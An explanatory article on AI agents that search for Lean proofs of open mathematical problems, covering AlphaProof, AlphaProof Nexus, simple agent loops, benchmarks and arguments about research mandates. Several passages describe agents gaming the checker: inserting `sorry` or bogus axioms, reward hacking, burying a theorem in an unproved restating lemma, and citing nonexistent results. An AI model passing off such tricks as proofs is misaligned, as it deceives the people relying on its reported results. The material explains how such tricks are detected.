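# Open-ended AI research in formal mathematics, where a computer can check the results

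## Proof assistants, open problems and research mandates

In open-ended AI research in formal mathematics, AI agents look for proofs of unsolved problems, and sometimes choose the problems too, while a separate computer program checks every step of their work. An agent is a language model that works for hours or days with tools such as a text editor and a command line, and decides what to try next as it goes. Most of this work uses Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. A proof assistant is software in which definitions, statements and proofs are written precisely enough for a computer to check.

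AI began to settle well-known open problems in 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) cite several cases in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a test of AI systems on open problems. In May, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he had found using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

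Machine checking makes formal mathematics an unusual case for AI safety. In most fields, anyone who wants to rely on an agent's work must either trust the agent or redo a good part of the work. A formal proof passes or fails regardless of who wrote it, and running the check takes little effort. The case for giving such agents more freedom to explore than they would get in other fields depends a great deal on exactly what the checker checks. So does the prospect of doing something similar in the experimental sciences.

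### How Lean represents a proof

A proof in a journal leaves out steps that other mathematicians can fill in, while a formal proof includes every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that is checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in principle do this by hand, but there are so many steps that in practice a computer does it.

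Every object in Lean has a type. The number 3 has the type ℕ of natural numbers, which Lean writes as `3 : ℕ`, and a function that doubles a natural number has the type `ℕ → ℕ`. The Lean project's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, explains that statements work the same way. A statement `p` is a type whose objects are the proofs of `p`, so `t : p` means that `t` is a proof of `p`. Proving a theorem means constructing an object of the right type. Logicians call such an object a term.

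The logical connectives then become ordinary kinds of data. A proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of `p` into a proof of `q`. A proof of "p and q" is a pair with one proof of each. A proof that there is a number with a given property is also a pair, containing such a number and a proof that it has the property. The statement `False` is a type with no objects, and "not p" is shorthand for "p implies False", so disproving a conjecture also means supplying a term.

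The textbook's first theorem, with the lines broken up for reading, is this:

```
variable {p q : Prop}
theorem t1 : p → q → p :=
  fun hp : p =>
  fun hq : q =>
  hp
```

The first line declares `p` and `q` to be arbitrary statements (`Prop` is the type of statements). The second names the theorem `t1` and, after the colon, states that if `p` holds, then if `q` also holds, `p` holds. The symbol `:=` separates the statement from the proof. The proof starts with `fun hp : p`, which means "suppose we have a proof of `p`, and call it `hp`". The next line does the same for `q`, calling its proof `hq`. The last line returns `hp`, the required proof of `p`.

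Lean can check this proof mechanically. The term `hp` has type `p`, because the proof introduced it with that type. The function that takes `hq` and returns `hp` therefore has type `q → p`, and the whole function has type `p → q → p`. This is the statement of the theorem, so Lean accepts the proof. If the last line were `hq`, the computed type would be `p → q → q`, and Lean would report an error.

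Long proofs are tedious to write in this style, so people mostly use tactics, which are commands that build the term for them. The tactic proof `by intro hp hq; exact hp` produces the same term as the three lines above. A VIASM (2026) lecture in Hanoi gives a slightly longer example, "P and Q implies Q and P". As a term, the proof swaps the two halves of a pair. The tactic proof takes four short steps, which split the hypothesis, split the goal, and close each half. Other tactics are complicated programs that run long searches and may well contain mistakes.

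Those mistakes do not endanger the theorem. As the Lean manual explains, every tactic outputs a term, which a small program called the kernel then checks. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to construct expressions in Lean's logic and check them. The kernel checks an AI model's proof in the same way, even if the model is unreliable, opaque or hostile. A soundness bug in the kernel (a mistake that lets a checker accept a proof of something false) would undermine this protection.

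### What sorry and an added axiom do

In Lean, the word `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. If an agent replaced the last three lines of the theorem above with `sorry`, Lean would still process the file but would print a warning. The placeholder can stand in for a proof of any statement, including `False`. People writing long proofs use it legitimately when they write the outline first, put `sorry` in the gaps, and fill them one at a time until the finished proof contains none.

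An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. An agent could write `axiom shortcut : p → q → p` above the theorem and then offer `shortcut` as its proof. The kernel would accept this because the term has the right type, but the agent would have assumed what it had to show. A bad axiom can also make false statements provable in the rest of the file. The textbook declares `axiom unsound : False` and derives 1 = 0 from it in a single line.

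The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, exposes both tricks by listing every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. According to the Lean reference manual, a sound result should depend on at most three: `propext` (equivalent statements are equal), `Quot.sound` (which lets mathematicians treat related objects as the same) and `Classical.choice` (a form of the axiom of choice). A `sorry` appears in the list as `sorryAx`. The command is worth running because Lean's editor puts check marks beside a proved theorem even when a lemma it depends on still contains a `sorry`.

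The manual distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class. For these it recommends a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy writes a file containing the statement, with `sorry` where the proof belongs. Comparator then checks whether the submitted code proves exactly that statement, using only permitted axioms.

### Mathlib and autoformalization

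Most proofs build on existing definitions and theorems. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of these, which Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started in 2017 and which human experts review. According to Hales, in October 2026 it contained nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code by more than 700 contributors. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, estimates that it covers most of undergraduate mathematics, much of graduate mathematics and selected research topics.

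An author can cite anything in Mathlib in one line but has to formalize anything that is missing, which can be a lot of work. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument used a deep result that Mathlib did not have.

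Until recently, people did this translation by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres in three dimensions, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In autoformalization, an AI system reads a paper and writes the Lean. Hales says this became a practical tool in 2026. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. still needed people to step in when its system got stuck on the prime number theorem. A year later Anthropic announced a formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines that its AI had produced in 11 days. In February 2026 Taylor found the process hard and the code very poor, but in November he reported that more than a dozen mathematicians in his research community had verified their papers this way. He often keeps the definitions and statements under human guidance and leaves the proofs to the model.

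### Why finding is hard and checking is mechanical

The kernel only computes types and compares them, because the proof term already specifies which rule or theorem applies at each point and to what. Someone looking for a proof has to find those steps. Thousands of known theorems might apply at any moment, and the decisive step may be an intermediate statement or a definition that nobody has thought of yet. Logicians showed in the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof.

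The gap between checking proofs and finding them is large in practice. The Lean kernel arena's *Test "mathlib"* times different checkers on the whole of Mathlib, which hundreds of people have built over nine years. Lean's official kernel takes 33.7 minutes, and the fastest checker takes 63 seconds. In a search for proofs, Epoch AI spent over $220,000 running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 68 open problems. The model solved five, and 172 attempts on the remaining problems produced no proof.

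Checking a proof mechanically can take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at its Fermat code, his own machine ran out of memory. He needed no new mathematics to compile the code, but he did need a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, as he recounts in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog, Xena.

### Erdős problems, and what "open" means

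Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many of the open problems that AI agents have attempted. He worked mainly in number theory and combinatorics and posed many hundreds of questions, some with cash prizes. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began to catalogue them on a website. *Erdős problems in the AI era* counts 1,221 problems in the database on 17 October 2026, of which 576 were resolved and 645 were not. The database recorded a solution in Lean for 318 problems.

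The questions are often easy to state. In one that the site listed as open in December 2025, two players take turns choosing whole numbers from 2 to n, and no chosen number may divide another. One player wants a long game and the opponent wants a short one. The problem is to determine how many moves the game can be guaranteed to last. Erdős did not specify who moves first, and Bloom notes that the answer may depend on it.

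"Open" on Erdős Problems means that Bloom knows of no solution. Every open entry carries a disclaimer to that effect and a warning that he may have missed some literature. In the site's FAQ, Bloom tells readers not to assume that an "unsolved" problem really is unsolved, and adds that he has sometimes reworded what Erdős wrote. In *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, a thread started by Huschenbeth (2026), Bloom said that deciding when a problem counts as solved is partly a matter of taste. For example, someone may prove a statement for all large numbers but leave a finite computation that nobody has run.

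This matters for any success rate that uses the labels. One project used AI to screen 700 problems marked "open", had human experts evaluate the output, and reported 13 successes. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions against reading 13 out of 700 as a rate of proof. The 13 include solutions the AI found in existing papers, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 were open.

### From narrow to broad mandates

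A research mandate is the instruction that sets what an agent works on. Mandates range from narrow ones, which fix the exact statement or task, to broad ones, which let the agent choose what to investigate as well as how.

The narrowest kind of mandate is to prove a given statement. Fermat's Last Theorem is an example. The statement is centuries old, and human mathematicians had already proved it. Anthropic's system only had to produce a version of the proof that Lean would accept. It could organise the work as it liked, but it could not change what counted as finishing.

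A looser instruction is to settle any problem on a list that people have supplied, by proving or disproving it. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom picked 68 conjectures that he considered difficult and significant, and a model could prove each one or its negation. Some might allow neither, since a statement can be independent of Lean's axioms. In the standard run, with $300 and 72 hours for each problem, GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture by finding a counterexample and proved another. Epoch AI's software handed out the problems one at a time, so the model chose whether to attempt a proof or a disproof, and by what method, but not which problem to work on. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project with a longer list, in which an agent tried all 353 Erdős statements then available in Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection and resolved nine. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems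 and in October 2026 published 372 groups of results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

The broadest mandate is "find questions worth asking and pursue them". *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) sketches an agent that does this in a loop. The agent picks a goal, which may come from outside or from the mathematics it already has. It tries to reach the goal within a time limit, keeps any partial results if it fails, learns from the attempt, and starts again. Picking the goal is the hard part, because a good conjecture has to be solvable without being too easy, and nobody knows what quantity such an agent should maximise.

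Some working systems do this on a small scale. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) presents FERMAT, an environment in which a program defines new concepts, forms conjectures about them and tries to prove or disprove the conjectures. A language model writes the measure of interest used to choose which concepts to develop. In elementary number theory and finite fields, these measures led to better discoveries than hand-written ones. It is less certain what these measures capture. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) observes that exploring agents either define interest relative to their own history or rely on a language model's judgment, and that their designers have not compared the results with what people select.

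### Four questions about a result

Someone who receives a result from an agent may want to know whether the proof is valid, whether the statement is the intended one, whether the result is new and worth having, and whether the agent behaved acceptably while producing it. The kernel checks only whether the proof is valid.

According to the Lean manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement anyone intended. Mathematicians call a mismatch a misformalization, and it means that a correct proof can prove the wrong thing. The comparator helps only because a trusted person has written the statement beforehand, which suits a narrow mandate. An agent that invents its own questions also writes its own statements, and often its own definitions, so somebody has to read them afterward.

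A proof assistant cannot check whether a result is new or worthwhile. The theorem `t1` is valid and means exactly what its author intended, but it is of no mathematical interest. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even when a problem really was open, experts may need considerable time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of existing work.

A proof term does not record how it was produced. It would be the same whether the agent had followed its instructions or had broken into another computer to get more processing power. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. The files an agent delivers can also do harm, because compiling Lean code can run arbitrary programs. Buzzard compiled the Fermat code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files.

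## How AlphaProof and later agents find formal proofs

AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind system that learned to write Lean proofs largely by trial and error. In July 2024 it solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for secondary-school students. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats proving as a one-player game. A position is the set of established facts and remaining goals that Lean displays partway through a proof. A move is a tactic, which AlphaProof writes as text. Lean runs the tactic and returns an error or a new position. In one of the paper's examples, the move is `let p := minFac (n! + 1)`, which gives the name p to the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. A well-known proof that there are infinitely many primes relies on this factor.

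AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses, so a proof with twelve tactics in a row scores −12 and a shorter proof scores higher. If a tactic splits the goal into parts, only the longest part counts. When one part takes three tactics and the other takes seven, the pair scores −7 rather than −10. This rewards AlphaProof for splitting hard goals into parts of similar difficulty.

### From a million problems to eighty million statements

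AlphaProof takes its learning method from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. A Go program can begin every practice game from the same empty board, but mathematics has no such starting position, so AlphaProof needed a very large number of statements to practise on. People had written far too few in Lean.

The team therefore trained the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate problems into Lean. Experts first formalized about 2,500 problems by hand. For problems that already had a trusted Lean version, the model then wrote its own version, and AlphaProof, running on little compute, tried to prove the two equivalent. Translations proved equivalent became new training examples, about 70,000 in the end. The finished translator turned roughly 1 million problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem.

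Many of these translations were wrong. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, the translator's first attempt was correct 60% of the time. The errors did little harm for practice, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. They would matter a great deal to someone who wanted the answer to the original problem.

### The network and the tree search

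AlphaProof's neural network has 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. It reads a position and produces a list of tactics worth trying and an estimate of how many more tactics the proof will need. Before any practice, it trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text, and then on 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing a position with the tactic a human author used there.

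To attack a theorem, AlphaProof grows a tree of positions with the theorem at the root. Each round follows one tactic after another down to a position that the search has not yet explored. The network proposes new tactics there, Lean runs them, and AlphaProof discards those that fail. The network also estimates how far the position is from a finished proof, and this estimate updates the record of every tactic on the path. On the way down, AlphaProof picks the tactic *a* with the highest value of:

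```
Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1)
```

Q(a) equals γ^(k−1), where k is the estimated number of tactics still needed and γ is a constant below 1, so it is higher when a finished proof looks closer. P(a) comes from the probability the network gives the tactic. N counts all earlier visits to tactics at this position, n(a) counts visits to this tactic alone, and c is a weight that grows slowly as visits accumulate. The second term is therefore large for a tactic that the network gives a high probability but the search has seldom tried. A tactic that looked good at first loses priority if the positions it leads to keep looking hard.

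When several goals all need proofs, the search concentrates on the one that looks hardest, since work on the others is wasted if that one fails. Unlike a chess program, which has to choose a move before it sees the reply, AlphaProof never has to commit to a step, so it keeps a single search tree until it finds a proof or a disproof or runs out of budget.

In the main training phase, a scheduler handed out statements from the stock of 80 million and chose at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove each one. It favoured statements that were new or that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and it allowed more search after each failure. The network learned only from proofs and disproofs that Lean had verified. This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day), and translating the problems took another 100,000 TPU-days. The team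 also ran each finished proof through the standard Lean program and checked its axioms. These checks are useful because training of this kind can lead to reward hacking, where a system gets a high score through a flaw in the scoring.

### Extra training on one hard problem

If search alone fails, AlphaProof can keep learning while it works on the problem. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalizations, lemmas that might help, and analogous statements. A conventional program adds more by systematically changing the hypotheses or the goal. Promising variants are used to generate others for up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands in total. A copy of the network then trains on the variants and the original problem together. It can learn from its proofs of the easier variants before it has solved the original.

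Hubert and colleagues measured the effect on 258 past non-geometry Olympiad problems and 189 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

| Average computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

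Searching 360 times as long raised AlphaProof's solve rate by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the longest training on variants raised it by about 15 more. With variant training, AlphaProof solved 76% of the Olympiad problems in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics.

For the 2024 Olympiad, DeepMind froze the system before the problems came out, and experts then wrote the five non-geometry problems in Lean by hand. Four of these required an answer as well as a proof ("find all functions such that..."). Gemini produced 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof eliminated wrong ones by disproving them. With ten minutes of search per candidate, it eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6.

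AlphaProof then proved both algebra problems and the number theory problem after training on variants of each for two to three days, whereas human contestants get nine hours for all six problems. One of the three it proved was problem 6, which only five contestants solved. It solved neither combinatorics problem. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

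### AlphaProof Nexus: filling gaps in a sketch

Olympiad problems have fairly short solutions that draw on a fixed stock of ideas. A proof of an open problem may be much longer, and a tactic-by-tactic search has trouble finding the overall plan. In Google DeepMind's next system, AlphaProof Nexus, a general language model plans the proof and AlphaProof fills individual gaps.

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) give the agent a Lean file containing the necessary definitions and the target theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Markers show which parts of the file the agent may edit. For a yes-or-no question, the theorem states that the conjecture is equivalent to an answer, which the agent may set to `True` or `False`. The agent can therefore decide as it works whether to try to prove or disprove the conjecture.

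The agent works on proof sketches, which are Lean files that compile but still contain gaps marked `sorry`. In each episode, an instance of Gemini 3.1 Pro takes a sketch, reasons about it in ordinary language and edits it, and Lean reports any errors after each edit. The model can also send gaps to AlphaProof, which runs in a search mode that uses less compute and doesn't train on variants. If AlphaProof finds a proof, it goes straight into the sketch. If AlphaProof finds a disproof, the model gets that result, which shows that its plan relies on something false.

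Several such subagents (ten in the team's comparison runs) work at the same time and share a population of sketches. Lean can check only whether a proof is complete, so a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, judges which sketches are promising. It compares seven at a time and ranks them, mainly by whether the strategy could work for the full theorem and whether the remaining gaps are routine. The system converts the rankings into chess-style Elo ratings, on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. It picks the next sketch to revise from the top 64, using a rule like the one in AlphaProof's tree search, which favours high ratings and few previous visits. A shared cache stores every gap that AlphaProof has settled, so it doesn't have to prove the same lemma twice.

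Erdős problem 125 is the team's worked example. Let A be the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the set of numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question, open since 1996, is whether sums of a number from A and a number from B have positive lower density. This means that, for some fixed percentage above zero, the sums make up at least that percentage of the numbers up to N for every large enough N. Counting does not rule this out, because there are more than enough pairs to cover every number.

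The model predicted that the answer was no and wrote a proof sketch for that answer. AlphaProof proved some bounds on the sizes of the sets, but not the central claim that the lower density is zero. The model concluded that this claim was too much to prove in one step and split it up. One new lemma stated that a power of 3 can come very close to a power of 4, and another that the sums leave a gap near where this happens. After a few more edits to the sketch, AlphaProof proved all the remaining steps.

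Members of A below 3^m are less than half of 3^m, and members of B below 4^k are less than a third of 4^k. If both powers are close to N, this leaves a gap in the sums between about 5N/6 and N. The full proof repeatedly thins out the sums in this way until the lower density is zero.

The agent resolved nine of 353 Erdős statements, and each of the nine cost a few hundred dollars in computing. Two of them concern sets in which no member divides the sum of two larger members, a topic that Erdős and Sárközy raised in 1970. The nine include parts and variants of problems. Adamczewski and Bloom found that they belong to seven numbered problems, four of which the agent had unambiguously resolved. The cost per statement is low partly because it excludes failed attempts. If each of the 353 attempts had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each statement resolved.

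Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the best-rated sketches from a sample of the failures. The agent had often put the whole difficulty into one helper lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and left that lemma as a `sorry`. Telling it not to do this did not help. In other sketches it left lemmas unproved and described them as established results that turned out not to exist. Both faults leave a `sorry` in the Lean code, whereas a reader could miss them in a long prose proof.

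The team also tested the agent on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which lists number sequences along with known and conjectured facts about them. Gemini translated the conjectures into Lean. To catch mistranslations, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition gave the correct first few terms of its sequence. It proved 44 of the conjectures, or 9%.

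In one problem, about how quickly a known optimization algorithm converges, the team let the agent edit the schedule of step sizes as well as write the proof. The agent found a new schedule and proved that with this schedule the error shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps, which improved on the earlier bound.

### How much special machinery does an agent need?

Early results suggested that the system built around a model mattered a great deal. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the collection of Lean statements used in the Erdős runs, includes a test on 100 research problems that mathematicians have already solved. A development version of AlphaProof Nexus solved 66% of them, AlphaProof alone solved 49%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro without the surrounding system solved 22%. On a matching set of 100 open problems, all three solved none at a modest budget.

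Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested a basic agent, without AlphaProof or the shared population, on the nine Erdős statements their full system had solved. The agent used separate copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, each editing a Lean file, reading the errors and leaving notes for its next episode. To the team's surprise, it solved all nine. The full system was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138, but about half as cost-efficient on the other problems in the detailed comparison. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic agent running on smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine.

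The rerun covered only the nine statements that the full system had already solved, so it does not establish how many of the other 344 the basic agent would have solved. It showed that a strong general model was necessary for these nine statements and that the rest of the system was not.

In *OEIS OPEN*, Adamczewski (2026) ran an even simpler agent on the same 492 OEIS conjectures. The model gets a command line, a text editor and a tool that reports its remaining budget, and it works until it succeeds or has spent $50. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, compared with 9% for AlphaProof Nexus. Each success cost $6 to $10 on average, about the same as for AlphaProof Nexus. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of a random subset of 100 conjectures with a limit of $200. Spending ten times as much raised the success rate by roughly ten percentage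 points.

Giving the model 476,000 mathematics papers to consult made no difference. Letting it delegate to subagents and keep a to-do list and a permanent memory also made no difference.

The simpler design does not explain the whole gap between 30% and 9%, because Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 came out two to three months after the Gemini model inside AlphaProof Nexus. The AlphaProof Nexus count was also checked more carefully, since experts reviewed the 44 statements it proved, while Adamczewski used the translations as they were and expects some to be wrong. The conjectures are mostly obscure. Gemini picked them for being suitable for automated proof and not famous, and for 47% of them the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references.

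Holding the model fixed gives a better test of the design. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) did this at Meta with a simple loop, also called h1. The model edits a Lean file and submits it, and a separate program checks the proof. If the proof fails, the next round starts from a summary of what worked and what didn't. Some successful attempts took many rounds, in one case 1,123, and the longest lasted 95 hours.

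With Gemini 3.1 Pro, h1 matched AlphaProof Nexus's 66% on the solved research problems, under a limit of $25 per problem instead of $100. With a $150 limit, it reached 73%. The same model had scored 22% without such a loop. On five open Erdős problems, also with Gemini 3.1 Pro, h1 did better than the full AlphaProof Nexus for less money. The sample is small and h1's developers ran the comparison, but the result is consistent with the rerun by Tsoukalas and colleagues.

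Moalla and colleagues find that some simple loops work better than others. Claude Opus 4.5 solved seven of the twelve 2025 Putnam problems in h1 but only four in another research team's setup built on Claude Code, a general coding agent. On 100 Putnam problems, Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Opus 4.5 in one simple loop and better in h1 at the same budget. They attribute such differences to an efficient connection to Lean, which compiles after each edit, searches Mathlib quickly, and reuses text the model has already processed. Reused text can cost a hundredth as much as new output.

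Using a better model in the same loop also helps. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 66% on the solved research problems with a $9 limit, compared with a $25 limit for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also settled eight of the 236 targets that the Formal Conjectures collection listed as open, including variants of two Erdős problems, three OEIS conjectures, and a question about whether a certain quantum state exists.

These results suggest that little of AlphaProof's specialized machinery is still necessary. An agent needs a strong general model, fast feedback from Lean and enough money to keep running. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the full AlphaProof Nexus had an advantage on the hardest problems. It may keep some of that advantage, though they expect it to shrink as models improve. Simpler designs also leave more decisions to the model. AlphaProof could only propose tactics, while the agent in OEIS Open can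 run any command inside a container with no network connection.

### FrontierMath Erdős

The results on OEIS conjectures give little idea of how agents do on problems mathematicians care about. In the first runs of FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI published on 1 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for a score of 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 all scored zero. Claude Fable 5 had resolved 44% of the OEIS subset with a smaller budget than the $300 per problem it had here.

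GPT-6 Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247 and took about 15 hours each. Across all of Epoch AI's attempts, including those with larger budgets, the model solved one of these problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. It solved three more problems in only some attempts, at costs between $363 and $1,384.

Including failed attempts in the cost shows the difference in difficulty more clearly. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at the OEIS conjectures cost about $130 per solved conjecture, if every failed attempt used its full $50.

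By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's page for the benchmark. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. OpenAI's solutions do not count toward any model's score, because the company did not work under the benchmark's limits on money and time. But they show that a low score at $300 per problem is weak evidence of what a company can achieve with its own models and budget.

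### AutoMath, which looks for its own problems

People supplied the problems in all of these tests, but AutoMath, a public program by Jeremy Kalfus, searches for open problems by itself. *An Automated Proof That R(B_8, B_10) = 37* (Kalfus and Lidický, 2026) describes how AutoMath's language-model agents assemble a queue of candidate problems, choose one or more to attempt, and keep a register of the problems they have tried and a folder of work on each. Apparent solutions go to separate verification and audit stages and then, if the user wants, to a queue for translation into Lean. The paper does not explain how the agents judge which problems are worth attempting.

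In about 30 minutes, AutoMath, using mainly GPT-5.4, found a problem in Ramsey theory and proved the result in the paper's title. A graph is a set of points, some joined by edges. The book graph B_n consists of n triangles that all share one edge. R(B_8, B_10) is the smallest number of points for which every graph contains B_8 or has B_10 in its complement, the graph that joins exactly the pairs the original leaves unjoined. Mathematicians already knew it was 37 or 38.

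To show that it is 37, suppose some graph on 37 points avoids both books. Then each edge lies in at most 7 triangles, and each edge of the complement lies in at most 9 triangles of the complement. An older formula, Goodman's identity, gives the total number of triangles in the two graphs from the number of edges d at each point. Together, these facts imply that the sum of 106d − 3d² over all the points is at least 34,632.

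For a whole number d, however, 106d − 3d² is at most 936, with equality only at d = 18, and 37 × 936 is exactly 34,632. So every point must have exactly 18 edges, and each limit on triangles must hold with equality. The graph would therefore be extremely regular, and a standard calculation with its adjacency matrix (the table that records which points are joined) rules it out, because the eigenvalues other than 18 would have to add up to −54 by one argument and to −18 by another.

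AutoMath found this argument in prose but failed to formalize it. Kalfus and Lidický wrote the published proof and later obtained a Lean version using GPT-5.5 Pro, with help from a colleague, Konstantin Slutsky. Earlier attempts with AI had often formalized only the last step, that the very regular graph cannot exist, and assumed the counting that leads up to it. Lean can certify a file like that, but the theorem in it is weaker than the one the paper needs. AutoMath had the broadest mandate of these systems, but people still had to check its result.

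The table below compares the mandates.

| System and task | Mandate | What the agent could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, 2024 Olympiad | Fixed statement | The proof | 3 of 5 problems |
| AlphaProof Nexus, optimization algorithm | Fixed statement with an adjustable part | The proof and the step sizes | Better convergence bound |
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős statements | Fixed list | Proof or disproof | 9 of 353 |
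| AlphaProof Nexus, OEIS conjectures | Fixed list | Proof or disproof | 44 of 492 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OEIS Open | Fixed list | Proof or disproof | 147 of 492 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in h1, open targets | Fixed list | Proof or disproof | 8 of 236 |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath Erdős | Fixed list | Proof or disproof | 2 of 68 |
| AutoMath | Free choice of problem | The problem and the method | R(B_8, B_10) = 37, formalized afterward |

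## Three views of how far machine checking justifies a broad mandate

Suppose an agent has a good record of proving statements in Lean, and someone proposes letting it choose its own problems. One possible view is that the agent may work on any problem it chooses, as long as a machine can check its results. Another is that it may try any method, but only on targets that people have stated and vetted in advance. A third is that a checked proof is only a small part of what research is for, so easy checking does little to settle what agents should be doing.

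Most of the relevant writing is about trust in proofs, how AI systems learn, or the aims of mathematics, rather than research mandates. In all three views, the step from "anyone can trust this proof" to how much freedom an agent should have is therefore a reconstruction from premises that people have mostly defended for other purposes.

### Checking is enough

In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, a talk at Stanford, De Moura (2026) told his audience that they needed to trust only Lean's small kernel, not him or his automation. One of his examples was a faulty proof that 3 is odd. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k, so the proof has to give a k and show that 3 = 2k + 1. De Moura gave k = 2, which makes the right-hand side 5, and Lean rejects the proof immediately even though it comes from Lean's creator.

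An argument for a broad mandate could start from there:

1. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem holds, no matter who or what wrote the proof.
2. If the kernel rejects a proof, nobody relies on it, so a failed attempt costs only the computing.
3. A proof is inert text, which has no effect on the world until someone decides to use it.
4. AI systems become good at tasks in proportion to how easily people can check the results, so agents that are free to explore should prove a great deal.
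5. If an agent's good results are easy to recognise and its bad results do no harm, nobody needs to supervise its choice of problems.
6. Agents that prove theorems in Lean can therefore have a broad mandate.

De Moura has defended only one of these premises, that it does not matter who or what wrote a proof. The premise linking checking to ability comes from *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei. The other premises are a reconstruction, including the one about supervision, on which the argument depends most.

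Mathematicians who use Lean already rely on each other in this way. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), de Moura says they seem to most love being able to work with people they have never met. Mathematicians used to have to read a stranger's lemma carefully or rely on that person's reputation. In a Lean project, the compiler checks the stranger's proof, and an AI agent can join on the same terms.

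The check also works on proofs that nobody fully understands. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a leading number theorist, asked for help with one of his own proofs, about which he had small, lingering doubts. Johan Commelin led a team that verified it in Lean with only minor corrections. According to de Moura, the team verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it. For someone who, like Hales, cares most about the consistency and reliability of mathematics, a checked theorem is a contribution even if its author is unknown or untrustworthy.

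The kernel runs the same computation whatever the prover's ability, so this kind of check does not get weaker as provers get cleverer. A human referee can be persuaded by a wrong argument, and this is more likely when the author is much more able than the referee. Machine checking is therefore attractive for AI safety, where a recurring worry is that people will be unable to judge the work of systems more capable than themselves.

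Failed attempts in mathematics also do unusually little damage. A failed drug trial may injure patients, and a failed chemistry experiment may destroy a laboratory. Epoch AI's 172 unsuccessful attempts on open problems cost a lot of money but left nothing to repair.

Unlike an agent that trades shares or runs a laboratory, which affects the world at every step, an agent that hands over a proof has no further effect until somebody decides to use it. That holds only if whoever compiles the proof does so in isolation, as Buzzard did with the Fermat code, because compiling a Lean file can run other programs.

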